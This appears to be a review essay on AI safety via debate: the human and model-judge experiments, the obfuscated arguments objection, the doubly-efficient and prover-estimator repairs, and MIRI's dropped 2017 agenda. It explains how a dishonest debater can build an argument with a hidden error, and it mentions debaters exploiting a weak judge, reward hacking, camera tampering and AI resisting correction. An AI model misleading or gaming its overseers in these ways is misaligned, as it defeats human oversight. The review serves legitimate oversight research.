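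"AI safety via debate" gives the example of a question about where to go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so Bob is ahead. Alice points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge may not have thought of passports, and never sees a full comparison of the two places. The debate follows a single line of argument until it reaches a point that the judge can settle.

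The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". A dishonest debater's statement must survive every possible reply, so the opponent needs only one reply that exposes it. If the claim is true, honesty is the best way to win, and systems trained to win against copies of themselves should learn to be honest. Irving and colleagues had a formal result for an idealised version of the game, but they thought the claim about real debates still needed testing. They also warned that debaters must not be able to fake the evidence. For example, a debate about how a coin landed is not useful if nobody ever reveals the coin.

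"AI safety via debate" reports a very small experiment in which the judge was a program that had to recognise a handwritten digit from a few pixels. Two debaters chose which pixels to reveal, and they could pick misleading pixels but could not invent any. Debate raised the judge's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four.

### Two negative results in 2022

Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) tested written arguments on human judges in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*. The questions came from QuALITY, a multiple-choice dataset about long texts, mostly science-fiction stories of about 5,000 words. They hired 14 experienced freelance writers, who read the stories in full and argued either for the correct answer or for a tempting wrong one. Each argument could have up to 500 characters, with one to three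 quotations from the story. Writers earned a bonus for each judge who chose their answer, and the bonus was five times as large for wrong answers because they are harder to defend. The published collection has 2,944 arguments, half of them for correct answers.

The judges were 194 crowd workers, who also earned a bonus for each correct answer. They had 90 seconds to look at the story and whatever came with it. Three judges answered each question in each of three conditions. Accuracy varied with the way the researchers had picked the wrong answer:

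- With the story alone, it was between 62.5% and 70.2%.
- With quotations from both sides as well, it was between 72.3% and 74.0%.
- With quotations and arguments, it was between 67.7% and 71.7%.

The quotations helped, which shows that the test could detect an improvement of a few percentage points, but the arguments added nothing. Nearly a quarter of the 91 judges who answered a survey said they had ignored the arguments because they mistrusted them. Time pressure was probably not the main reason for the null result, since limits of 60, 90 and 120 seconds gave similar results in a pilot.

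The writers had not replied to each other, so Parrish and colleagues suspected that debate needs at least one exchange. They tested this in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022). A new group of 10 freelancers (12 according to the appendix) wrote replies to the earlier arguments. In a sample the researchers checked, at least 85% of the replies clearly addressed the argument they were meant to answer. The judges were the 16 most accurate of 32 freelancers from a pilot. They had up to five minutes per judgment, could read the story as before, and could abstain. In the first round, the payments made it worth abstaining unless a judge was at least 60% sure, and the team later raised this threshold to 75%.

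| Judges should abstain unless | Shown with the story | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% sure | Quotations | 74.8% | 17.5% | 7.7% |
| 60% sure | Quotations, arguments and replies | 72.2% | 20.7% | 7.1% |
| 75% sure | Quotations | 66.7% | 13.7% | 19.6% |
| 75% sure | Quotations, arguments and replies | 64.7% | 13.3% | 22.0% |

Neither the arguments nor the replies had a statistically significant effect. With only 16 judges, the experiment could have missed a small benefit or harm. Parrish and colleagues concluded that debate is not a helpful format for reading comprehension but left open whether it might help with highly technical tasks.

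### Hiding the text from the judge

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Michael, Mahdi and colleagues also used QuALITY stories but did not let the judges read them. Judges saw only the debaters' statements and short quotations that the software marked as genuine. Nineteen people took part as debaters and judges, 12 of them undergraduates from New York University's debate team. A debater could write 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 of quotation. The judge could ask questions and decided when to stop. Debates lasted 2.7 rounds on average and revealed only 3.5% of the story.

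The researchers ranked judges by the score

log₂(probability given to the correct answer) − 0.05 × number of extra rounds

and ranked debaters by the logarithm of the probability that the judge finally gave to their answer.

Their comparison condition was consultancy, in which a single expert argues for a randomly chosen answer that is wrong half the time. Judges knew this and could question the expert. They were right in 84% of 154 human debates and 74% of 96 human consultancies (p = 0.04). The comparison was not perfectly controlled, because the team introduced consultancy about four months after it began collecting debates, and the set of participants had changed by then.

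When GPT-4 replaced the human experts, debate's advantage over consultancy disappeared, with 78% accuracy for debate and 80% for consultancy. GPT-4 debated poorly, and 35% of the quoted material in its debates had already appeared, compared with 3% in human debates. It was also poor at deceiving judges, who were right 87% of the time when the dishonest consultant was GPT-4 but only 60% of the time when the consultant was human. Scores included a penalty for length, and a judge who immediately reported 50% would have scored −1. Human debates averaged −0.89 and GPT-4 debates averaged −1.20, so only the human debates beat that baseline.

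Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, got much better results from model debaters. GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 drafts of each argument, and the researchers used it again to choose the most persuasive one. Debates had three rounds, and both debate and consultancy had a 900-word limit. The team recruited 30 human judges and kept 21, based on how well they agreed with each other and explained their answers. These judges made 953 judgments on 47 questions. The unaided human accuracy comes from 480 further judgments on a separate set of 24 questions.

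| Judge | Debate | Consultancy | No help | With the full text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 88% | 78% | 60% | About 89% |
| Language model | 76% | 54% | 48% | 92.5% |

The figure for humans with access to the full text comes from QuALITY's creators. Khan and colleagues expect it to be too low for the questions they selected, which are easier.

The experiments also varied how persuasive the experts were. More persuasive debaters made the model judge more accurate, because they improved more at defending correct answers than wrong ones. More persuasive consultants made the judge less accurate. This matters because training would reward debaters for persuading the judge, without independently checking whether they were right.

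### Nine tasks with model judges

In these experiments, the debaters had an advantage only because they could read a text that the judge could not. A future AI system might instead reason better than its supervisor about information that both can see. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested both situations in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, using 128 questions from each of nine tasks. In three tasks, an article was hidden from the judge. The other six included mathematics, logic and questions about images. The debaters were copies of Gemini 1.5 Pro, and the judges were all language models, four in total and of varying ability.

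Debate beat consultancy on every task. On the tasks where an article was hidden from the judge, debate also beat letting the judge answer alone, except with the weakest judge, Gemma 7B. But every judge did better still when it could read the article.

Results were mixed on the text tasks where nothing was hidden from the judge. Gemma 7B and Gemini 1.5 Pro, the latter judging copies of itself, were more accurate without debate. GPT-3.5 did better with debate (p = 0.037), while the difference for Gemini 1.0 Pro was not significant (p = 0.1). Kenton and colleagues regard these last two judges as the most informative, because they were weaker than the debaters but not too weak to follow them. The GPT-3.5 result is borderline and comes from one of several comparisons, so it is not strong evidence that debate helps.

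### What changed after 2022

| | One turn (2022) | Two turns (2022) | Human debaters (2023) | GPT-4-Turbo debaters (2024) | Nine tasks (2024) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Could judges read the text? | For 90 seconds | For up to 5 minutes | No | No | No on three tasks; nothing hidden on six |
| Rounds | 1 | 2 | 2.7 on average | 3 | 3 |
| Quotations | Copied from the text | Copied from the text | Verified | Verified | Verified, on three tasks |
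| Debaters | Freelance writers | Freelance writers | Mostly university debaters | Model, best of 16 drafts | Model, best of 4 drafts |
| Debaters' incentive | Bonus per judge persuaded | Bonus per judge persuaded | Ranking by the judge's final probability | Instructed to win; most persuasive draft used | Instructed to win; most persuasive draft used |
| Compared with | Text and quotations, no arguments | Text and quotations, no arguments | Consultancy | Consultancy; no help | Consultancy; no help |

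The number of rounds probably does not explain the reversal. Khan and colleagues found that model judges were most accurate after one or two rounds, and Kenton and colleagues saw no significant change when they cut three rounds to one. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports equal accuracy for one and two turns. These results all come from model judges, and rebuttals may be more useful to people. In Michael and colleagues' experiment, judges had stopped after a single round in a quarter of the human debates they got wrong. Letting judges ask questions made no difference to human accuracy in Khan and colleagues' experiment.

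Genuine quotations alone can't explain it either, since the 2022 judges had them too. But they still mattered in both periods. Khan and colleagues gave model judges quotations alone, arguments alone, or both, and accuracy was highest with quotations alone and lowest with arguments alone. Any free text gave the dishonest side more room to mislead. These results agree well with the one-turn study, where quotations helped and arguments did not. If Michael and colleagues had included a condition with only the two sides' quotations, debate might not have beaten it.

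Debater skill made some difference. Human judges were noticeably less accurate when Khan and colleagues used weaker models as debaters. But in an early trial, the same team used GPT-4 the way Michael and colleagues had, without choosing among drafts, and human judges still reached at least 86% accuracy. The prompts and format must therefore have mattered too. The 2022 arguments were not obviously poor either, since the researchers rated a sample of them above 7 out of 10 on average.

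The incentives to persuade were similar in all five experiments, but training might strengthen their effect. In the study of self-play, the researchers trained some models to win debates and others to persuade a judge as lone consultants. They then showed judges pairs of opening arguments that each side had written without seeing the other's. Although the format was the same, judges were more accurate when the arguments came from models trained to debate. Training against an opponent had apparently made the arguments more informative, even when the opponent could not reply.

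The most likely explanation for the reversal is that the later judges could not read the text. The 2022 judges had the story and quotations and could answer about three-quarters of the questions correctly without arguments, so they had less to gain from the arguments and could ignore them. People in the later experiments, who did not have the story, answered only 50% to 60% correctly without arguments and had to rely on the debaters. This is an inference, because none of the five experiments varied only the judges' access to the text.

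The 2022 result has held up under its original conditions. Someone who can consult a source and already has the best quotations from both sides gains little or nothing from short written arguments about it. But the experiments never tested judges who cannot check the source, which is much closer to the situation debate was designed for. They also did not test model debaters, debaters trained to win, or judges who reason less well than the debaters. If researchers had abandoned debate in 2022, they would have given up a whole research direction because of two implementations in which judges had unusually little need for a debate's help.

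### Consultancy as a baseline

Beating consultancy does not show that debate is better than no debate. Michael and colleagues designed consultancy as a worst case, in which the expert is dishonest half the time. Kenton and colleagues call it a weak baseline for that reason.

A rough calculation shows how much depends on the 50% rule. In Michael and colleagues' experiment, judges were right 60% of the time with dishonest human consultants. If half the consultants were dishonest, the overall accuracy of 74% implies about 88% with honest ones. Now suppose that consultants chose their own answers and were right 90% of the time. If judges reacted as before, their accuracy would be

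0.9 × 88% + 0.1 × 60% ≈ 85%

which is slightly higher than the 84% for debate. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022), people who chatted with one unreliable AI assistant did substantially better than either the assistant or they themselves had done alone.

Kenton and colleagues tested a version in which the expert picks a side. In open consultancy, the consultant argues for the answer it would give itself. In open debate, one debater does the same and the other has to oppose it. The expert chose correctly on 71% to 88% of questions, depending on the task type. On the tasks with a hidden article, judges were more accurate overall with open consultancy, but when the expert had chosen the wrong answer, judges were much better at noticing it with open debate. The choice therefore depends on whether a developer cares more about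 average accuracy or about catching a capable system's mistakes. Catching mistakes may matter more in training, because a judge who accepts them would reward them.

Khan and colleagues showed that judges who lack the text do better with debate than with no help. This is useful evidence, but those judges started with almost no relevant information, so they had plenty of room to improve. The more demanding comparison is with a judge who already has the same information as the debaters.

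### Debate as a source of training rewards

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, May 2026) compared debate with a fairer form of consultancy. One copy of a strong model wrote a solution to a programming or logic problem and defended it. A second copy, the critic, could agree or disagree. A weaker model saw the problem, the solution and the arguments, and judged whether the solution was correct. The consultancy baseline had no critic. The 976 programming problems had automatic tests and the 120 logic puzzles had known answers, so the researchers could check every judgment.

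The experiments measured judges' macro-F1, which averages how well a judge identifies correct solutions and how well it identifies wrong ones. A judge therefore can't score well by approving everything.

| Debaters | Judge | Task | Gain over open consultancy, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 14.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 14.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | 15.7 |
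| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programming | 1.4 (not significant) |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 (not significant) |

With a simpler prompt, the gain in the first row was 7.3 points. In the three successful pairings, the judge approved 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the wrong solutions and rejected correct solutions about as often as before. This kind of improvement is more useful for training, because approving a wrong solution reinforces bad reasoning.

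Elasky and colleagues found two conditions that separated the successful pairings from the others. The critic had to be better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions, and the judge had to check the critic's objections instead of just summarising them. Neither condition held in the two unsuccessful pairings. Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule, but a developer could check both conditions before using debate.

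Removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference, which is further evidence that extra rounds add little. Most of the benefit came from a single independent critique, so for some purposes developers could replace a full debate with a solution, one critique and a verdict. But Elasky and colleagues measured the quality of the rewards without training a model on them. Rebuttals might matter more during training, if the prospect of a reply discourages false claims.

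### The gap between debater and judge

Debate may work best when the debaters are moderately stronger than the judge. Debaters that know no more than the judge and reason no better have little to contribute, while a much weaker judge may not be able to follow them or tell which side is right. Kenton and colleagues' results on tasks without a hidden text fit this pattern, since debate harmed the performance of the weakest judge and of the judge that was the same model as the debaters. However, these models also differed in other ways that might explain the results.

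In practice, the gap is likely to grow as AI systems improve. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels and colleagues (2025) estimated how this would affect oversight by modelling it as a game between a weaker overseer and a stronger system. They measured ability with Elo ratings, the chess system in which a 400-point lead means winning about ten contests out of eleven. Each player's skill at the game rises linearly with general ability between two plateaus, one where the player is too weak to play and one where further ability makes no difference.

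Engels and colleagues fitted this model to four games and then estimated how often oversight would succeed across a 400-point gap in general ability. They considered nested oversight, in which trusted models oversee somewhat stronger ones, which then help oversee the next generation.

| Game | Estimated success rate |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia, a game of hidden identities | 13.5% |
| Detecting a backdoor in code | 10.0% |
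| Wargames | 9.4% |

Debate did best by a wide margin but would still fail nearly half the time, and all four success rates fell further when the overseen system was stronger. These estimates come from fitted curves and simplified games, so the exact percentages may not apply to real supervision. They do suggest that results at one gap, such as Khan and colleagues' 88%, don't reliably predict results at a much larger one.

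### People and models as judges in 2026

The largest gap in current experiments may be between the best models and ordinary people. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, October 2026) reports five experiments with 507 people. The questions concerned ten scientific and technological developments that few people know much about, such as the history of supersonic airliners. Participants first chose between two statements, one true and one false. They then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, with three turns of up to 100 words each, and chose again. The researchers arranged for about half the participants to start with a mistaken general belief about the topic. The experiments used no hidden text, so debate had to help people judge claims they lacked the background to assess.

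| Condition | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, followed by a related question | 50.6% | 58.4% |
| Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate, before a group discussion | 52.0% | 63.0% |
| Debate, before a discussion with two models | 50.5% | 54.3% |

Only the first improvement was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests (p = 0.028). The discussions added little. With individual answers combined in a vote that gave confident judges more weight, accuracy also rose significantly, from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it.

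The gain for human judges is encouraging but not conclusive. The debate group started below 50% and the consultancy group slightly above it, so part of the difference may be a return towards chance. After the debate, people still chose the wrong statement more than 40% of the time. The researchers wrote the statements themselves and did not have experts check them.

The results for model judges were less favourable. When the models were given no instruction about what to believe, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that was not quite statistically significant, and the small model Gemma 3 4B's fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Most of these models started with high accuracy, probably because they had learned the relevant facts in training, so a debate had little to add.

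In other tests, Carro and colleagues instructed a model judge to hold either a correct or a mistaken belief. Debate raised Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy from 91.4% to 93.4% when the belief was correct and lowered it from 13.1% to 8.1% when the belief was mistaken. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy with a mistaken belief rose, but only from 3.5% to 20.2%. The judge had instructions both to answer from the assigned point of view and to change its mind if the debate gave good reasons, so some failures may reflect conflicting instructions more than an inability to judge arguments.

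These weaknesses matter because people cannot read every debate in a large training run. Irving and colleagues already expected that models trained to predict human judgments would have to decide most debates. Carro and colleagues describe two 2026 studies that used debate in training. In one, training with a weaker model as judge raised accuracy on mathematics, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge's errors. In the other, debate training led to less reward hacking (earning high scores without doing the task as intended) than a standard method based on AI feedback.

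## The obfuscated arguments objection to debate

The experiments with judges tested whether debates help people and models choose the right answer, but a more basic objection to debate would hold even if the judge never made a mistake. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano (2020) found that a dishonest debater can often give a long argument containing an error that neither side can locate. They called this an obfuscated argument and had no fix for it. They based the objection mostly on reasoning, supported by examples from human debates.

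Barnes and Christiano had been running debates about physics problems, with people as debaters and judges. When dishonest debaters found a trick, the team changed the rules to stop it. For example, some debaters made an ambiguous statement and later chose whichever meaning suited them, so the team added cross-examination, which lets the opponent question a copy of the debater saved when it made the statement. In human debates, a teammate played the copy. None of these rule changes stopped obfuscated arguments.

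### A hundred steps and one error

Suppose a dishonest debater defends a false answer with an argument of 100 plausible steps. The conclusion depends on every step, and exactly one is wrong. Both debaters know that the conclusion is false, perhaps because they solved the problem another way, but neither knows which step is wrong. The honest debater can truthfully say only that each step has a 1% chance of being wrong. If the rules require the honest debater to attack a single step, they will pick the flawed one only 1% of the time.

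If the judge rejects an argument because the honest debater says there is an error somewhere, a dishonest debater can defeat any sound argument of 100 steps by saying the same thing. Checking a few steps barely helps the judge tell a sound argument from a flawed one. The table assumes that the judge starts out thinking the argument is equally likely to be sound or to have one error.

| Steps checked, all correct | Probability that the argument is sound |
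|---|---|
| 1 | 50.3% |
| 10 | 52.6% |
| 50 | 66.7% |
| 89 | 90.1% |

Debate is meant to save the judge from checking every step, so checking them all would defeat its purpose. It would also require a nearly perfect judge. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, point out that each extra check gives the judge another chance to reject a true claim. A judge who is right about each step 99% of the time would pass all 100 steps of a sound argument only 37% of the time.

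A debater can build an obfuscated argument without knowing where the error is. To defend a false claim F, Barnes and Christiano suggest choosing a statement A that is about 50% likely to be true, then asserting both "A" and "A implies F". Because F is false, "A implies F" is false if A is true, and true if A is false. So exactly one of the two assertions is false, and someone who doesn't know whether A is true can't tell which. Splitting each assertion again in a similar way gives four assertions, one of them false, and after seven rounds there are 128.

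Their simplest example uses RSA-2048, a very large number that nobody has factored. A quick test proves that it is not prime without finding its factors. The dishonest debater claims that it has no prime factors below some number X and none above it. One of these claims must be false, but a debater who could reliably tell which one could also factor the number. Barnes and Christiano thought a judge could learn to distrust this argument. They were more worried about the physics problems, where honest arguments were also long and could fail because of one bad step. They believed they could construct obfuscated arguments for every physics question they were studying, but they had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the errors.

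### The complexity-theoretic case for debate

In 2018, Irving and colleagues proved that debate can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, even if the computation takes exponentially long. The judge has to check only one short path through a huge argument. Barnes and Christiano extended the result to the class NEXP by adding cross-examination.

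Both proofs assumed debaters with unlimited computing power. Nobody expected to build such debaters, but researchers hoped that an AI system with a compact understanding of a problem could guide the judge to the right part of an argument too large for anyone to read. Obfuscated arguments undermine that hope, because a debater can know that a conclusion is false without knowing where the argument for it fails.

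Barnes and Christiano concluded that when debaters have limited computing power, a judge can trust only conclusions in a much smaller class, MA. Roughly, these are conclusions with a complete proof short enough to write out and check. The debaters might as well write out their whole proofs and have a model trained to imitate a human judge check them. This was an approach failure in the original protocol that larger models would not fix, because a dishonest debater can use the extra computing power to make its argument longer.

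Barnes and Christiano made an exception for arguments whose conclusions are true unless many steps are wrong. If a false conclusion requires at least 20 errors in 100 steps, ten random checks will find at least one error about 90% of the time. But they thought many important decisions could not be justified this way. An expert may be right to feel 90% sure because of long experience, yet be unable to write an argument that a layperson can check step by step.

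### Christiano's search for counterexamples

Barnes and Christiano did not show that AI debaters would learn to obfuscate, and the approach Christiano described in *My research methodology* (2021) did not require them to. Christiano alternates between proposing an alignment method and looking for a plausible story in which it fails. The failure can be an AI that deceives its developers and resists correction, or a method that is too inefficient to compete with unsafe ones. One such story is enough to rule out the proposal in its current form. For example, Christiano rejected training an AI on human ratings of predicted videos because it might learn to tamper with the cameras, though he admitted this was far from certain.

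The stories also have to survive criticism. In one, an AI predicts events by simulating the world atom by atom. Christiano noticed that the computer would have to simulate itself, which is impossible at that level of detail. The story still seemed plausible with a less detailed simulation, so he went back to revising the proposal.

Thinking of one way a method could fail is usually quicker than working out how it will behave in practice. Researchers can look for failures using very simple imaginary cases, without knowing what future AI systems will look like. If every proposal fails, they may learn from the failures what makes alignment hard.

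Researchers using this standard may reject methods that would have worked well enough in practice, and perhaps no method can meet it. Christiano estimated a 25–50% chance of finding one that does, and about a 50% chance that no big theoretical insights were coming and only empirical work would matter. The standard is also vague, because people can disagree about which stories are plausible. Christiano therefore recommended doing theoretical and applied work in parallel. Researchers using this method respond to a counterexample by revising or replacing the proposal while keeping the same goal.

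### Doubly-efficient debate

In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) revised the protocol so that one debater writes out the complete argument, down to steps that a person could judge directly. The other debater reads all of it and points to one step, and the judge checks only that step. An honest debater can now find the error among 100 steps, because it can check each one by predicting what a person would say.

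They proved that for an argument of T steps, the honest debater wins using computing time only slightly more than proportional to T, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgments does not grow with T.

People do not always agree, so a second version of the protocol uses probabilities. Suppose a debater reviewing research on caffeine and learning says that a person would find a serious flaw in a certain study with probability 3/4. If the opponent objects, human raters look at the study, and the first debater wins if the share who find a flaw is close enough to 3/4. This version also assumes that, for some constant K, changing the probabilities of all the human judgments by at most ε changes the probability of the final answer by less than K × ε. The number of judgments grows with K², and even when K is 1, the protocol as written calls for millions of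 judgments of the disputed step.

The main assumption is that a debater can write out a complete argument that people could check. This avoids obfuscation by giving up the original hope of exploring arguments too large to write out. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) explains that this restriction is serious because an AI's own reasoning may be short while the version a person could judge is far too long to produce. The 2023 paper lists this as an open problem.

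### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, went back to breaking claims into parts, but no longer required the second debater to find the error:

1. The prover answers the question, and the estimator gives a probability that the answer is yes.
2. The prover breaks the claim into a few subclaims, and the estimator gives probabilities for them, including how they depend on each other.
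3. The prover picks a subclaim and says whether the estimator's probability for it is too high, too low or about right.
4. That subclaim becomes the new claim, and they repeat the process until they reach a claim that a person can judge.

The prover earns points by correctly predicting the direction of the estimator's errors. The protocol detects these errors by comparing the estimator's probabilities at one level with those at the next and, at the end, with the human judgment.

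In the example with 100 steps, the estimator can say that exactly one step is wrong and that each is equally likely to be it. Each step then has a 99% probability of being correct, while the conclusion is certainly false. The prover doesn't know where the error is either, so it will probably pick a correct step, for which the estimate is off by only one percentage point. The prover gains almost no points from obfuscation because points depend on how far off the estimate is.

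The main theorem compares what honest and dishonest provers can earn:

honest prover's expected payoff ≥ 1 / ρ^(d+1)

any prover's average payoff ≤ c / ρ^(d+1) + η

Here d is the number of levels, c is the share of questions the prover answers correctly, and η is a margin that shrinks as the estimator uses more computation. The number ρ measures how sensitive the argument is to small errors. If η is small enough, a prover that often lies earns less than an honest one.

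The estimator needs only moderately more computation than the prover, provided each claim has few subclaims. The computation grows roughly as 8^q for a claim with q subclaims, so splitting a claim into 100 subclaims at once would be infeasible, but an argument with 128 assertions could be split over seven levels, with two subclaims per claim. The proof shows that a good strategy for the estimator exists, but developers can't run the procedure that constructs it without knowing the true answers, so they would have to hope that training finds one.

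The first inequality depends on stability, which means that if each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρ × ε. Suppose two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, and the claim is that most of them do. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to change the conclusion, so ρ is 4. In a proof that needs all 100 of its steps, ρ is 100, because a 1% risk at each step can add up to certain failure. The honest prover must also be able to correctly answer every subclaim in its own argument.

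An unstable argument for a false conclusion still fails, so the protocol is safe without this assumption. But a true conclusion also fails if the prover can support it only with unstable arguments. When Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) summarised the work in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, Barnes praised the mathematics but replied that the protocol did not solve the original examples. The problem in 2020 was to distinguish sound arguments from obfuscated ones, and a judge can always avoid being fooled by rejecting both. Irving agreed that the result should not greatly change anyone's view of how serious the problem was.

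The theorem in the first version was also wrong, because of a mistake in the definition of stability. Three other researchers found and fixed the mistake, and are now co-authors on the July 2026 revision. The corrected definition limits errors in each subclaim's overall probability, while the original used probabilities that depended on other subclaims.

### Objections and tests in 2026

In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) question whether developers can count on having two equally capable AI systems, one of them truthful. They prove that a single system can convince a judge who relies on spot checks if the computation is robust, meaning its output stays the same when a small fraction of the human judgments change. They also cite a proof that no such method works for every computation, because some outputs depend on every judgment being correct. Robustness differs mathematically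 from stability, but it excludes the same kind of fragile argument that troubled Barnes and Christiano.

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) shows that a judge can decide a debate after reading very little of it, for example 23 bits for a computation with about a million elementary operations. But the proof again assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, so it does not address obfuscation. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) raises a separate concern, that even honest debaters may reveal information they should not.

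*When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) reports the first training experiment with prover-estimator debate, which used models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and questions about long texts. The experiment failed. The smallest estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, the provers barely changed their behaviour, and their subclaims often had little to do with the original claim. Guan and Hou blame a mismatch between the protocol's incentives and what training can teach, and say that small models are not the only reason.

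Their evidence does not establish that. The models could not reliably break down a claim or judge a subclaim even with the text in front of them, and the 8-billion-parameter model trained for only 120 rounds. The experiment had no setting in which the same training was known to work, so the failure is at least as likely to have come from the tools or the scale. It also used shallow debates and did not measure obfuscation. It does show that a proof about ideal play does not guarantee that ordinary training will find the right strategy.

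### What a repair still has to do

The counterexample refuted the strongest hope for the original protocol, but researchers kept the goal of using debate to supervise stronger systems. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, lists a solution to obfuscated arguments as one of the things debate needs to work. The counterexample also gives researchers a specific test for any new protocol, which must defeat an argument with a hidden error without rejecting sound arguments of the same form. Doubly-efficient debate does this only for arguments short enough to write out. Prover-estimator debate can handle longer ones, but only if the sound arguments are stable.

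Barnes suggests that the problem may be rare in practice, if honest debaters can usually find a compact, stable argument for what they know. Barnes also sees a way forward in a protocol that could determine whether the debaters would know which part of an argument contained an error, if there was one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest handling mathematical subclaims separately, with computer-checkable proofs, and using prover-estimator debate for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

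It is still unclear how often obfuscation would occur in real debates. Irving said in 2025 that the experiments since 2020 had been too weak to detect it, so their failure to find it is not evidence that it is rare. He hoped to build datasets designed to provoke obfuscated arguments.

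## MIRI's 2017 research agenda, dropped without a decisive test

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, gave up on its main research effort in 2020 after about three years of work, nearly all of it private. MIRI had not found a specific fault to repair, whereas debate researchers had one from the obfuscated arguments objection. MIRI's leaders did not know whether the theory was wrong, the problem was too hard or they had gone about it badly.

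Eliezer Yudkowsky and two others founded MIRI in 2000 to bring about smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible. Yudkowsky had assumed a more intelligent machine would also be more moral. He soon decided this was a mistake, and from about 2003 the organisation concentrated on what people now call alignment.

### Agent foundations and deconfusion

From 2013, MIRI worked mainly on mathematical problems that it called agent foundations. It wanted a theory that covered agents that are part of the world they reason about, as real AI systems are. Such an agent is smaller than that world, has to reason about itself, and may contain parts that work against each other. Textbook theories of rational choice treat an agent as separate from its environment, like a chess player looking at a board.

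One result, logical induction, concerns uncertainty about mathematics. A person who hasn't calculated the trillionth digit of pi might reasonably assign a 10% probability to it being 7. Standard probability theory requires that probability to be 0 or 1, because the definition of pi determines the digit. Logical induction describes how a reasoner could assign sensible probabilities to such facts before working them out.

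Soares (2018), by then MIRI's executive director, explained in *2018 Update* that these theories were meant for "deconfusion", which means becoming able to think about a subject without constantly talking nonsense, and not for building an AI system. At age ten, Soares could not make sense of eight plus infinity, and neither could the best mathematicians of 1700. Later mathematicians found concepts that let a student think about it clearly. Soares thought that "optimisation" and "aiming" an AI at a goal still lacked such concepts.

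### The new directions

MIRI (2017) announced that it would explore new research directions while continuing with agent foundations. Its leaders had become more worried that smarter-than-human AI might arrive fairly soon.

Soares described three themes. The most ambitious was to find new foundations for optimisation, as an alternative to gradient descent, which trains a neural network by making many small adjustments that reduce its errors. Soares expected advanced systems trained that way to be too opaque to align, even if researchers made them more robust. The alternative would be as broadly applicable but transparent from the start. The other two themes were to work out how parts of a thinking process could be easy to understand, and to run software experiments on deeper alignment problems than anyone had yet tried.

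This work involved writing programs, mostly in Haskell, to test the researchers' intuitions, so MIRI could use good engineers as well as the unusual kind of mathematician that agent foundations required. The work had grown out of a project Benya Fallenstein started about three years earlier. Soares wrote that "none of us expect this research to die soon".

The 2017 directions had no agreed test of success. Soares said that the new algorithms would not be sorting cat pictures any time soon, and that for the moment people would have to judge progress mostly by abstract arguments, with only weak support from demonstrations. It is much harder to say what result would have shown that these directions were not working than it is for a probe or a debate protocol, which can fail against a baseline.

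### Why MIRI kept the results private

In 2018, MIRI made its research "nondisclosed-by-default". Results would stay inside the organisation unless someone made a specific decision to release them. Soares gave several reasons:

- Explaining half-formed ideas to outsiders takes time, and few of them had found MIRI's earlier theories useful.
- A better understanding of optimisation might help other people build more powerful AI before anyone could make it safe.
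- Researchers who worried about that danger were holding back from whole areas of thought. In closed retreats, they reported that they could think more freely.

Soares used two analogies to explain why nobody could tell in advance how dangerous MIRI's discoveries would be. Interval arithmetic calculates with upper and lower bounds instead of single numbers, which keeps errors under control but does not make computers faster. If the discoveries were like that, MIRI should publish them widely. They might instead be like probability theory, which cannot by itself classify a picture but was central to the development of machine learning.

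He also expected substantial drawbacks. MIRI would get less feedback from other scientists, find it harder to recruit and raise money, and be less able to help researchers elsewhere. He still predicted that the policy would speed up the research overall.

### Doubts about the approach, progress and time

In late 2019, MIRI reported "steady progress" but disappointing concrete results. A year later, in MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), Soares said the project had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main focus. Some staff left, some tried to rescue the work, and others moved on to different experiments.

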